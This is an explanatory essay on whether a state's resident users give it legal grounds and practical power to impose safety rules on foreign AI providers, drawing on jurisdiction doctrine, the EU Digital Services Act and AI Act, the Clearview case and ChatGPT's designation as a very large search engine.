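# Using a country's user base to enforce safety rules on foreign AI providers

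## Users, providers and jurisdiction: the terms of the problem

User-base jurisdiction is a state's claim to regulate a foreign company because people in the state use its service. The claim matters in artificial intelligence because the companies behind the most widely used models are based in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, while the people who use the models live nearly everywhere. A provider is the company that develops a model or service, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A government outside that small group of countries may want a provider to keep sexual material away from children, or to test its next model for the ability to help with a cyberattack. The provider's staff, computers and money are mostly abroad, but it has users in the government's own country, sometimes a great many. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a help page,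 puts the average monthly users of ChatGPT's search features in the European Union at about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

Some laws already apply to providers based on where their users are. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, applies to services offered to people in the Union wherever the provider is based. California also ties its AI laws to the user's location, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), and one of them, SB 942, covers AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users. On paper, a company in Tokyo has the same duties as one in San Francisco, but it may have no reason to obey.

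### Making rules, trying cases, compelling obedience

Suppose a workshop sells toys coated in lead paint by post to families in another country. That country's parliament can ban lead paint on any toy sold to its residents, including toys posted from abroad. Lawyers call this authority to make rules prescriptive jurisdiction. If a child falls ill, a court there may also have jurisdiction to adjudicate, meaning the authority to hear the parents' claim. But if the parents win and the workshop's money is in a bank abroad, the court's bailiffs cannot go there and seize it, because enforcement jurisdiction, the authority to compel obedience, normally ends at the border. Officials can act only on what is inside their own country, for example by stopping the parcels at customs or freezing anything the workshop keeps in a local bank.

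The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter of a handbook on international law, sets out these three kinds of jurisdiction and describes enforcement as "primarily territorial". It gives the example that the United States may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even if the court had authority over the parties and the country had authority to make the rule.

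*Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024) is a joint report by lawyers from Europe and from China, which is home to several large providers. It concludes that a state's rules may reach beyond its borders, but that the authority to make a rule does not by itself justify enforcing it on another state's territory without consent. The report distinguishes only between making rules and enforcing them, and drops adjudication as a category because courts partly develop rules and partly apply them. This choice matters little here, because the problem with a foreign AI provider is that a state may be able to make a rule but not compel the provider to obey it.

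There is a practical reason for treating rule-making and enforcement so differently. Several countries can write rules for one company at the same time, and the company can often follow all of them, but several police forces cannot all give orders in the same building. A raid on a foreign company's data centre changes something on foreign soil, while a statute that covers the company changes nothing there until somebody acts on it.

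### How a model reaches residents

A claim based on users requires that someone can count them, which depends on how the model reaches them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places ways of releasing a model on a spectrum from closed to open. People can reach the most closed models only through a particular app or website. Other companies can call less closed models from their own software. Anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights") of open-weight models and run them on suitable hardware. Four routes matter for a government trying to count users.

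The simplest way to use a model is through the provider's own app or website. This is a hosted service, in which the model runs on computers that the provider controls and every conversation passes through them. The provider can therefore count its users, though not exactly. The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines to count theirs, and the European Commission explains how in *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023). A person can count as a user without having an account or buying anything, and someone who visits on both a phone and a laptop should count once. Providers may leave out bots if they can detect them, but the duty to count users does not entitle them to track people to get a more accurate number. The count covers only what the law regulates. OpenAI's figure of 185.6 million, for example, covers users of ChatGPT's search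 features and excludes people who use the chatbot only to draft letters.

Many residents use a foreign model without dealing directly with its provider. A local bank, for example, may build its customer assistant on one and send each question through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one company's software use another's. The provider sees the bank's account and the volume of requests, but not necessarily the depositors, and an account may belong to a lone programmer or to a bank with two million customers. The volume of requests is also an unreliable measure of how many people use the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that API traffic is high in volume and that programs generate much of it. The bank is probably best placed to count the people using its assistant.

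Regulators can still assign responsibility on this route without counting users. The European Commission (2025) did so in its guidelines on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. They address the case where a developer supplies a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many products) to a firm outside the EU, which builds it into a product for the EU market. The developer counts as the model's provider in the EU unless it has clearly ruled out distribution and use there, in which case the firm that built the product counts as the provider.

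A third party may also host the model on its own machines and sell access. Sometimes it has a contract with the developer, but it may not need one if the model is open-weight. In that case, as *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out, the host is not a customer of the developer's own paid service. The host can count its users, but they would not appear in any figure the developer could publish. Ansari notes that the company that trains a model, the company that runs it and the person who types the question are often three different parties. A threshold based only on the developer's own users therefore misses everyone who uses the model through a third-party host.

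The remaining users are people and firms who download the weights and run them on their own hardware. A website that distributes the files can count downloads but not users, since one copy may go unused while another serves a whole ministry, and either owner can pass it on. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), after the download the developer cannot observe use from a central point or take the model back.

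A model can reach users by several of these routes at once. Alibaba sells access to its Qwen models through its cloud business and also publishes weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot opened a hosted service for its Kimi K3 model and published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July 2026. In the first week, a regulator could have estimated the number of users fairly well from Moonshot's records, but after the weights came out those records could supply only a minimum.

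### Duties on a service and duties on a model

"Safety rule" covers two kinds of obligation. Service duties concern what happens when people use a product, such as what a child can see, how the company handles illegal content, and whether a chatbot misleads voters before an election. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, a notice of 31 August 2026, lists duties of this kind. The three services must assess and reduce the risks they create for minors, users' physical and mental well-being, elections and public security, among other things.

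Model duties apply to the trained system itself, whatever product it is used in. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act sets out the main ones for the most capable general-purpose models. Providers must evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce large-scale risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse. These duties usually apply once training passes a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), although the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A provider can therefore cross the threshold before it has any European users. The Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since 2 August 2026.

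The two kinds of duty differ in geographic scope. A provider can often perform a service duty one country at a time, by checking ages in France or showing Brazilian users the number of a Brazilian helpline. But it tests a model for dangerous capabilities once, and the result holds for every country. Securing the weights also matters to every country, because thieves who copy them can use them anywhere. The number of a country's residents who use a service is therefore a reasonable measure of how many people there could be hurt if the service is badly run. It is a much weaker measure of the danger from the model, since a criminal could use a stolen model to attack hospitals in a country where nobody has an account.

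Duties to evaluate the model itself are still rare outside the largest jurisdictions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identified 97 relevant provisions, 25 of which apply to providers. Only four of those 25 focus on evaluating the model itself, three in Singapore and one in Britain. The count does not show why, but governments may see little point in ordering tests that a foreign laboratory can decline to run, or they may have started with the harms their citizens complain about.

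Some rules cover both the model and the service built on it. In July 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, where the provider intends that use or has failed to take reasonable precautions against it. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list precautions for the model, including cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, and for the service, including filtering outputs and acting on users' complaints. The recitals also suggest that providers who keep effective control through a platform or web interface could track and report misuse, and they say that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, including when the release is open source.

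That allowance reflects a technical difference between hosted and downloaded models. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains, a company that hosts its model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off an abuser, update the safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this for copies that others have downloaded. Most service duties depend on these abilities. Testing before release does not, and the AI Act's testing duty for the most capable models also covers open-source ones. Incident reporting is a duty on the model, but it fits open models less well because a developer can report only what it learns about, and it may learn very little about downloaded copies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests using indirect signals, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted systems, but acknowledges that these do not fully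 make up for the missing information.

### The right to regulate and the power to do it

Discussions of the subject tend to confuse whether a country's users give it the right to regulate a provider with whether they give it the power to enforce its rules, because the number of users figures in both questions. A country can have one without the other. The parents with the lead-painted toys had the law on their side but no way to collect. Conversely, the American Society of International Law notes that the United States may enforce a foreign judgment against assets on American soil even if it had no authority to make rules for the case itself.

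The legal scholar Dan Jerker B. Svantesson has proposed deliberately joining the two. Writing on Oxford University Press's blog, he starts from Goldsmith and Wu's observation that governments can control online activity from abroad only through "local intermediaries, local assets, and local persons". Svantesson rejects the word "only", because a determined government can also forbid the foreign company to trade in the country, declare debts owed to it unenforceable there, or forbid residents to deal with it. He calls these "market destroying measures", and argues that a state has justified jurisdiction over online conduct wherever it can effectively use them on the market concerned. An attraction of the proposal is that it limits the punishment to the country's own market. A company that won't accept the rule can leave that market and carry on elsewhere, and the government doesn't need to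 threaten its chief executive with arrest.

This is a convincing account of the power governments have, but not of when they are right to use it, because the ability to close a market does not depend on the reason for closing it. A government that shuts out a chatbot for refusing to hand over dissidents' conversations passes the test as easily as one that does so to protect children. The test is also of little use for downloaded weights, where the developer may have no local trade to destroy.

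A country may have the power to close its market to a provider without the closure mattering much to that provider, even when the country's users give it a strong legal claim. Under the Digital Services Act, whose text appears in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), a provider without an office in the Union can fall under the Act if it has a significant number of users in a member state relative to that state's population. A country of one million people outside the EU, where 400,000 use a foreign chatbot, would have a strong ground for a legal claim by the same test. But 400,000 people are about 0.2 per cent of the number OpenAI reports for ChatGPT search in the EU, and a provider deciding whether to obey or leave will look at that percentage. European authorities can also reach OpenAI Ireland Limited, the Irish company that publishes the EU count, while the small country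 may have no such company within its borders.

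## When local users justify binding a company abroad

A country where 400,000 people use a foreign chatbot needs a legal basis for applying its rules to the company behind it. No general treaty provides one. Judges and legislators developed the accepted grounds piecemeal, in disputes over a collision at sea, several cartels and a hotel bill, and lawmakers have since adapted them to online services and AI.

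### Territory and effects

In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish coal ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when the *Lotus* docked at Constantinople. France objected that Turkey had no authority over a Frenchman's conduct aboard a French ship in international waters. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, split six to six in 1927, and its president's casting vote decided the case in Turkey's favor.

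The court held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. This limit protects a foreign provider's data centre from a raid. But the court also held that states have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to people and events abroad, unless a specific rule forbids it. It gave a narrower reason too, which was that part of the offence had taken place in Turkey. The deaths had happened on a Turkish ship, and the judges treated the ship as Turkish territory.

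Governments later reversed the outcome for collisions by treaty, and many lawyers no longer accept that a state may regulate whatever international law does not forbid. The American Law Institute, a body of senior US lawyers, concluded in 2018 that there must be a "genuine connection" between the state and the thing it regulates. The narrower reason is still more widely accepted, and it applies well to AI. If a chatbot tells a teenager in Lisbon how to hide an eating disorder, the advice reaches her in Lisbon even if the computers are in Texas.

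Cartel cases took the idea further, because nothing physical had to cross the border. In the Alcoa case of 1945, foreign aluminium producers had agreed through a Swiss company to limit their output. Judge Learned Hand held that American antitrust law covered an agreement made abroad if its makers intended it to affect imports into the United States and it did affect them, a rule now called the effects doctrine. The US Supreme Court applied it in Hartford Fire (1993) to London reinsurers accused of conspiring to restrict the liability insurance sold to American businesses. The majority held that the law covered foreign conduct that was "meant to produce and did in fact produce some substantial ..." in the country.

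The EU's Court of Justice endorsed a version of the doctrine in 2017, in a case about the chipmaker Intel. Under its "qualified effects" test, EU competition law covers conduct abroad if it will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the Union. The European Commission had found that Intel paid Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, to delay laptops containing a rival's chips. Intel replied that it had sold Lenovo the chips for delivery in China, and that few of the laptops would have reached Europe. The court held that the deal was part of a wider strategy to shut the rival out, that the Commission could judge the strategy's effects as a whole, and that probable effects were enough.

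A provider with millions of users in a country would have trouble denying that its service has foreseeable and substantial effects there. But the effects doctrine is too broad, because an attack on a hospital with a stolen model would also count as a substantial effect. If foreseeable harm were enough, any country could claim jurisdiction over any provider of a dangerous model, however few of its residents used the model.

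### Targeting

Courts dealing with the internet wanted a narrower test, since people anywhere can read a web page. The leading European case, decided in 2010, joined two disputes, Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof. In Hotel Alpenhof, a German found an Austrian hotel on the internet, booked by email, stayed, complained about the service and left without paying. The hotel sued him in Austria. He argued that, as a consumer, he could be sued only in his home country. He was right if the hotel had directed its business towards Germany.

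The Court of Justice required evidence that the trader intended to do business with people in Germany, and held that a website's being accessible there was not enough. The court listed possible evidence, including prices in a foreign currency, a telephone number with an international code, a domain name such as ".com" or ".de", paid search advertising aimed at foreigners, and mention of an international clientele. Existing customers were therefore relevant only as evidence of the trader's intent.

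The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, applies the same idea to companies with no base in the Union. Article 3(2) covers them when their handling of personal data relates to offering goods or services, free or paid, to people in the Union, or to monitoring how people behave there. Under the regulation's preamble, too, an accessible website is not enough to count as an "offer".

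Some of these signs are less useful for chatbots. A hotel that translates its website into German has chosen to seek German customers, but a large language model can answer in Croatian or Swahili because its training data included them, and its developer may never have thought about Croatia or Kenya. A free service also has no prices to show in local currency. Availability in a country's app store is better evidence, because the provider usually chooses the countries in which its app appears.

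### "Substantial connection" and the AI Act

The Digital Services Act can bind a foreign company solely because it has many users in the Union. The Act covers services offered there by companies with a "substantial connection" to the Union. Under Article 3(e), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, that connection can come from an establishment in the Union or from "specific factual criteria". These are a significant number of users relative to the population of the member state or states concerned, or "the targeting of activities towards one or more Member States". The law firm Burges Salmon (2023) notes that the Act mirrors the GDPR in reaching companies outside the Union but defines "offering services" differently. An important part of that difference is that the Act accepts user numbers as an alternative to targeting, while under the GDPR they can only serve as evidence of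 it.

The AI Act's basic reach, by contrast, does not depend on the number of users. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, Article 2(1)(a) covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", as well as those that place AI systems on the market or put them into service there, wherever the provider is established. "Placing on the market" means making the model available there for the first time, so a company that sells access to one firm in Vienna is covered as fully as a company with fifty million subscribers.

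Article 2(1)(c) goes further and covers foreign providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their work) "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Suppose a recruitment agency in Dubai uses an AI system to rank job applications and sends the ranking to a client in Milan. The system has no user in Europe, but the client uses its output there. This provision covers AI systems but not general-purpose models, so a developer that supplies only a model is covered only if it meets the market test. The amended text of Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. A California laboratory that trains a powerful model and keeps it in-house is therefore largely outside the Act, even if the model could harm Europeans.

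The reach of the output rule is unclear. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) points to a mismatch between the article, which covers output used in the Union regardless of intention, and the preamble, which refers to output "intended to be used" there. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a single AI-generated item, made in India and shared on social media in Europe, which could bring the original provider under the Act. The Commission's transparency guidelines now exempt cases involving nothing more than "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use". But Slaughter and May notes that other Commission guidance suggests a ban on European use in the provider's terms may not be enough to make that use unauthorised. The preamble's test is better for a foreign company, because the company can control whom it serves but not where other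 people share the output.

### Two uses for a count of users

Under the Digital Services Act, a user count can be evidence that a foreign company has a connection with the European Union. It can also measure the company's size, to decide whether a service the Act already covers should carry heavier duties. The Act calculates the count differently for each purpose.

Whether a provider has a connection to the Union depends on its users as a share of the population, and a large enough share in one member state is sufficient. The heaviest duties depend instead on an absolute number, 45 million monthly users across the Union. To make that threshold workable, Article 24 requires platforms and search engines to publish their user counts at least every six months. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, regulators can also demand an up-to-date figure at any time and an explanation of how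 the provider calculated it.

A chatbot with 150,000 users in Malta, and none elsewhere in Europe, would reach about a quarter of the Maltese population. That is a good argument for a substantial connection, even though the service has only a third of one per cent of the users needed to trigger the heaviest duties. Two million users spread across the Union in proportion to population would make up less than half a per cent of the population of each member state. That might not count as "significant" anywhere, in which case a regulator would probably have to prove targeting instead. The Act does not set a percentage for "significant", so the exact threshold is unclear.

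User numbers also matter under the AI Act, but only as a measure of scale. The Commission may consider how many registered users a general-purpose model has when deciding whether to put it in the most heavily regulated class. By then, the Act already applies under the market test.

### When a provider has users it never sought

Suppose a small company in Seoul releases a free chatbot for Korean students. A Croatian influencer praises it, and within a month 500,000 Croatians, about one in eight, are using it. The company has not advertised in Croatia, has no Croatian app listing and has never answered an email in Croatian. Under the GDPR's test for offering services, it could argue that it never intended to serve people in Croatia. Under the Digital Services Act, assuming the chatbot is a type of service it covers, the number of users could be enough. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Hannes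 Snellman's *Chapter I*, confirms that user numbers and targeting are alternatives. It excludes only "mere technical accessibility", and here 500,000 people are using the chatbot.

The objection to relying on user numbers alone is that the company did not choose to have users in Croatia. It is hard to plan for a rule that applies because people there started using the service, and a small developer might learn of its Croatian obligations only after breaking them. But a hosted service can usually estimate which country its users are in from their internet addresses. Once the company has checked, it can block Croatia, or it can keep serving 500,000 people there and accept that it has a Croatian business. By the second year, its original lack of interest in Croatia is a poor defence, though it was a good one in the first month.

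A large number of local users should be enough to bind a foreign provider once it knows, or plainly ought to know, about them and has had time to respond. It should not be enough if the provider has seriously tried to keep the country's residents out and they get in by disguising their location. Otherwise, a company that left a market would still be bound by its rules and would have less reason to leave completely.

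It is probably rare for a provider to have many users in a country without showing any sign of targeting it. The preamble to the Digital Services Act lists an app's availability in a national app store as one such sign, along with local advertising and customer service in the local language. For instance, when the Chinese company DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator in 2025 that EU law did not apply to it, its app had been available in Italian app stores.

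### Clearview AI, a company with almost no British customers

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from public websites into a database and sells searches of it, mainly to police and security agencies. A client uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the system returns similar faces with links to where they appeared. In May 2022 Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner, fined Clearview £7,552,800 for including UK residents in its database and issued an enforcement notice. At the time the company had no office in Britain, and its clients were in the United States and countries such as Panama, Brazil and Mexico. Its only British customers had been a small number of organisations that ran 721 searches during a trial between June 2019 and March 2020.

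The Commissioner relied on the GDPR's provision on monitoring behaviour, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. A lower tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, because Clearview's clients were doing the work of foreign states. The Upper Tribunal set that decision aside on 6 October 2025 in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* and held that the Commissioner did have jurisdiction.

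The judges interpreted "monitoring" broadly to include automatically collecting and sorting data so that somebody can profile people later. They accepted a comparison with a camera recording in a hotel lobby, which monitors guests even if nobody ever watches the recording. They also held that the law reaches a company whose data handling is closely related to monitoring by someone else. The law therefore covered Clearview both for its own collecting and for its connection with its clients' monitoring.

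Clearview's lawyers argued that comity, or respect for other states, required the narrowest possible reading of any law that reaches abroad. They cited a 2021 case in which the UK Supreme Court stopped the Serious Fraud Office from demanding documents held overseas by an American company with no British presence. But the statute in that case did not mention foreign companies, whereas the GDPR expressly covers them. The tribunal therefore gave the GDPR its ordinary reading, and Clearview's counsel had conceded that on such a reading the company would be in "grave difficulty". A parliament that wants its law to bind foreign AI providers would do well to say so expressly in the statute.

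The tribunal also refused to require a minimum amount of activity. Clearview had argued that it would be disproportionate to apply the whole GDPR to a company with so little activity involving Britain. The judges replied that proportionality would matter when a tribunal considered the fine and the notice themselves, but did not affect whether the Commissioner had the authority to issue them.

The ruling is not final. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) records that Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026, and no judgment had appeared by early December. According to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), the company denies that it monitors anyone or that its work "relates to" its clients' monitoring. It also argues that services to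 foreign states are exempt. Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the Commissioner, told the court that if Clearview itself is monitoring people, the appeal fails even if that exemption applies.

Clearview is evidence that a state may protect residents affected by a foreign system they never signed up for, provided its legislature has clearly said so. It is not a precedent for jurisdiction based on a user base, because the British residents in the case were the people in the photographs, and hardly any of them can have used the service. The case helps a government concerned about, for example, fake sexual images of its citizens made by users in other countries. It does not help regulators collect fines, and Clearview has left fines from several European regulators unpaid.

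### When a state may demand a change worldwide

A state with jurisdiction over a company still has to decide how much of the service to change. In 2016 the French privacy regulator, CNIL, fined Google €100,000 for not removing certain links worldwide from search results about people who had requested their removal. Google had agreed to remove the links only for searches made in Europe. In Google v CNIL (2019) the Court of Justice held that EU law required Google to remove the links across the Union and to stop or seriously discourage Europeans from finding them through foreign versions of the site, but did not require worldwide removal.

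The judgment protects companies less than it seems to. As the Upper Tribunal pointed out in Clearview, the court accepted that the EU had the power to impose a worldwide duty and found only that the legislation had not done so. The court also left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing a person's privacy against the public's access to information.

Nine days later the same court decided Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland. An Austrian politician had asked Facebook to take down a post that called her a "corrupt oaf". The Court of Justice held that EU law on online services did not prevent an Austrian court from ordering removal worldwide, as long as the order complied with international law. It left the national court to work out what international law required, which was the hardest part of the question.

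Neither judgment gives a general test, but a worldwide order is easiest to defend when a local one would not protect the state's residents. An age check for French users protects French children without changing anything in Canada. But hiding British residents' faces only from searches made in Britain would achieve almost nothing, because the police forces using Clearview are abroad. The only effective remedy is to remove those faces from the database. Such an order would still cover only British residents' data, and Clearview could go on searching for everyone else.

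A further problem is that duties on the model are hard to limit to one country, because the provider tests it only once. A government can avoid issuing a worldwide order by making the test a condition of entering its market. The Court of Justice accepted a similar approach for airlines in 2011. The EU's emissions scheme applied only to flights that took off from or landed at a European airport, but it counted emissions from the entire journey, including the part over the ocean. By the same reasoning, a country could require evidence of tests done in California before a model goes on sale locally, while leaving the provider free to sell an untested model elsewhere.

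A provider that is legally free to limit a change to one country may still find it impractical to do so. If a rule requires changes to the model itself, keeping a separate version for one region can take too much computing power, according to Slaughter and May, and some companies may prefer to make the change everywhere. An order that legally applies in one country then changes the service for people elsewhere, whose governments never asked for it. Such an order is easier to justify if it specifies the result the country wants for its own users and lets the provider decide how to achieve it.

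### Several states, one provider

The most widely used chatbots have users in nearly every country. If local users justify jurisdiction, well over a hundred governments can claim jurisdiction over the same company, and critics fear that it will face orders it cannot reconcile. Twenty countries may want risk reports in twenty formats, which is expensive, especially for a small provider, but not impossible. But a company cannot comply with both orders when one state tells it to keep users' conversations for investigators and another tells it to delete the same conversations.

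Worldwide orders are more likely to conflict with other countries' laws. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results in every country. That company was accused of selling a Canadian rival's technology as its own. Later that year a federal court in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. The Canadian judges had said that Google could ask for the order to be changed if obeying it would break another country's law.

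Comity is the usual reply to such fears, but courts differ on how much it requires. In Hartford Fire, the London reinsurers pointed out that Britain had its own system of insurance regulation, under which their conduct was lawful. The majority saw no true conflict, because British law did not require anything that American law prohibited, so the reinsurers could obey both. Justice Scalia, dissenting with three colleagues, thought the court should ask whether applying American law was reasonable, given where the conduct took place, the nationality of the parties and the strength of each country's interest in regulating it. He thought Britain had much the better claim on those factors.

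The majority's test is easy to apply, but it favours the strictest country. If one state forbids chatbots to discuss a banned political party anywhere in the world, and every other state permits the subject, a provider can obey all of them by making sure its chatbot never mentions the party. The majority's reasoning would find no conflict, even though one government would have limited what the chatbot could discuss in every other country. Under Scalia's approach, judges would take this into account, but companies would have less certainty because judges may weigh the same interests differently.

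In 2004 the US Supreme Court offered a more workable answer, in a case about an international vitamin cartel. Foreign buyers wanted to sue in America over high prices they had paid in their own countries. The court ruled that they could not do so when that harm was independent of any harm in the United States, and asked why American law should displace Canada's decision about how to protect Canadian customers. The same approach to AI would let Brazil decide how to protect Brazilian chatbot users and Japan how to protect Japanese ones, and most of the apparent overlap would disappear. It would not help with a model that the provider cannot vary by country. No international court routinely settles such disputes between regulators, so a provider that receives incompatible orders about the same model has to persuade one government to give way, disobey it, or leave its market.

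## Deciding which foreign providers are covered

A government with a legal basis for regulating foreign providers still has to decide which ones to cover. A student project with nine hundred Spanish users does not need as much supervision as a service with a hundred million users, and no regulator has the staff to supervise every provider that closely. Legislators usually pick a quantity, such as users, revenue or the computation used in training, and put heavier duties on companies above a threshold. The EU's Digital Services Act has the best-tested rule based on users, which the European Commission first applied to a chatbot in August 2026.

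### The 45 million rule

The Act's strictest duties start at 45 million average monthly users, about a tenth of the Union's population. The European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) explains that the Commission must adjust this number if the population rises or falls by 5 per cent from its 2020 level. That would take a change of about 22 million people, and by October 2025 the population had grown by 2.7 million.

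Companies must publish their user figures every six months. If a company reports 45 million or more users, averaged over the previous six months, the European Commission consults the member state where the company has its European base and then adopts a designation, a formal decision that the service has reached the threshold. The company has four months from notification to comply with the extra duties. The Commission revokes the designation once the number has stayed below 45 million for a full year. It removed the pornographic site Stripchat from its list in May 2025, and the site's extra duties ended four months later.

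A service can grow a great deal before the strictest duties apply to it. Temu, a Chinese-owned shopping site, opened its marketplace in the EU in April 2023. The Commission designated it in May 2024, and by October 2024 Temu was reporting about 93.7 million monthly users in the EU. Temu had traded there for about seventeen months before the strictest duties applied, although the Commission cites the case as proof that the process is fast, and it was fast by the standards of EU procedure.

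### How ChatGPT became a search engine

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature, which lets the model search the web, in October 2024. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* records 11.2 million monthly users at the end of that month and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, just short of the threshold. On 22 October 2025, OpenAI reported 120.4 million for the next six months, to September, which is nearly three times the threshold.

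The number was high enough, but the strictest duties apply only to online platforms and online search engines, and the Commission had to decide whether ChatGPT was either. In February 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission aimed to finish by the end of March (Stieffatre, 2026, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*). The Commission missed that date. In late April OpenAI published a new figure, 159.1 million for the six months to March. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the case.

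The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 and gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance, about fifteen months after OpenAI first published a user count above the threshold. OpenAI supplied the count itself, but deciding what kind of service ChatGPT is took ten months.

### Whether a chatbot is a search engine

The Act defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results "in any format". Supporters of designation relied on that last phrase. Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi argued in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) that a chatbot which reads several websites and summarises them does the job of a search engine, whatever its answer looks like. The preamble to the AI Act contains a similar view of chatbots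 that search the web and combine what they find into a single answer. The Commission agreed, calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web.

The requirement that a provider be an "intermediary" is harder to meet. The Act regulates companies that carry, store or point to other people's material, whereas ChatGPT writes its own answers. Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that, for this reason, a large generative model could not be a hosting service (one that stores material for its users). In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) reply that OpenAI also stores things that users supply, including their prompts and "custom GPTs", which are versions of the chatbot that paying users set up and can publish for others. The reply works well for custom GPTs, since people upload them deliberately and strangers can find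 them. It is weaker for prompts, because someone who asks about a rash wants an answer and may not want OpenAI to keep the question.

Custom GPTs come close to what the Act calls an online platform, so the Commission might have used that category as well, though OpenAI has not published how many people use them. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* suggests a reason not to use it. Platforms have some protection from liability for what their users post, and OpenAI might have claimed the same protection for what its model writes. This risk looks exaggerated, because the protection covers only information provided by users, and the model's output would not count as that even if a public library of custom GPTs were treated as a platform.

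### Conversations without a search

Much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no web search, and it is unclear how far the designation covers that use. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives the example of a local election. Asking for the candidates' names probably falls under the covered service, but discussing whom to vote for may not. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objected that the Act's strongest obligations do not cover emotional dependency and manipulative design. A lonely teenager may talk to ChatGPT every night without triggering a search, yet duties about minors and mental well-being ought to protect users like her.

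The Commission has designated only part of a service before. In January 2026 it designated WhatsApp for Channels, a broadcasting feature with 51.7 million users, and WKZO reported that private messaging was not affected. But the Act also requires a designated company to assess risks from "related systems", and in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see a case for treating ChatGPT's chat function as such a system.

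They are probably right. Private WhatsApp messages are written by other people, and removing Channels would not change them. ChatGPT, however, uses the same model and the same text box whether or not it searches before answering, so a fault in how the model responds to someone in distress will appear in both kinds of conversation. Still, the Commission had not published the text of its decision by early November 2026, and OpenAI may well argue for a narrower reading.

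How the Act applies to a chatbot also depends on whether the chatbot is part of another service. A Commission official told Stieffatre that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is part of X. In that case, the network's designation can cover the chatbot. The Commission had designated X in 2023, so it could open an investigation into Grok in January 2026 without deciding whether Grok was a search engine.

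### Who counts as a user

The dispute over chat without search also affects the user count. Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user towards the 45 million, partly because the model triggers searches automatically. They cite an estimate that it does so for 46 per cent of prompts. If every prompt had a 46 per cent chance of triggering a search, someone who sent ten prompts in a month would have a 99.8 per cent chance of using search at least once, so counting only people who used search would give almost the same total as counting everyone. But the chance varies between users. Some people only ask for help with their essays and could send a hundred prompts without triggering a search.

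The choice of method makes no difference for ChatGPT, because its search users alone put it far past the threshold. A rival with 50 million European users, 38 million of whom had used search, would pass the threshold only if all its users were counted.

The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, dealt with a similar problem in September 2025, when it ruled against the German clothing retailer Zalando. Zalando sells its own stock on its website and also lets outside sellers use it. Only the outside sellers' part is an online platform under the Act. More than 83 million people a month used the site, but Zalando argued that the platform had only about 30 million users, an estimate based on the value of the outside sellers' sales. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), Zalando could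 not say which visitors had seen outside sellers' products, so the Commission was entitled to assume that all of them had. Courthouse News reported that seeing a product page was enough to make someone an active user, and that shoppers often could not tell who the seller was until checkout.

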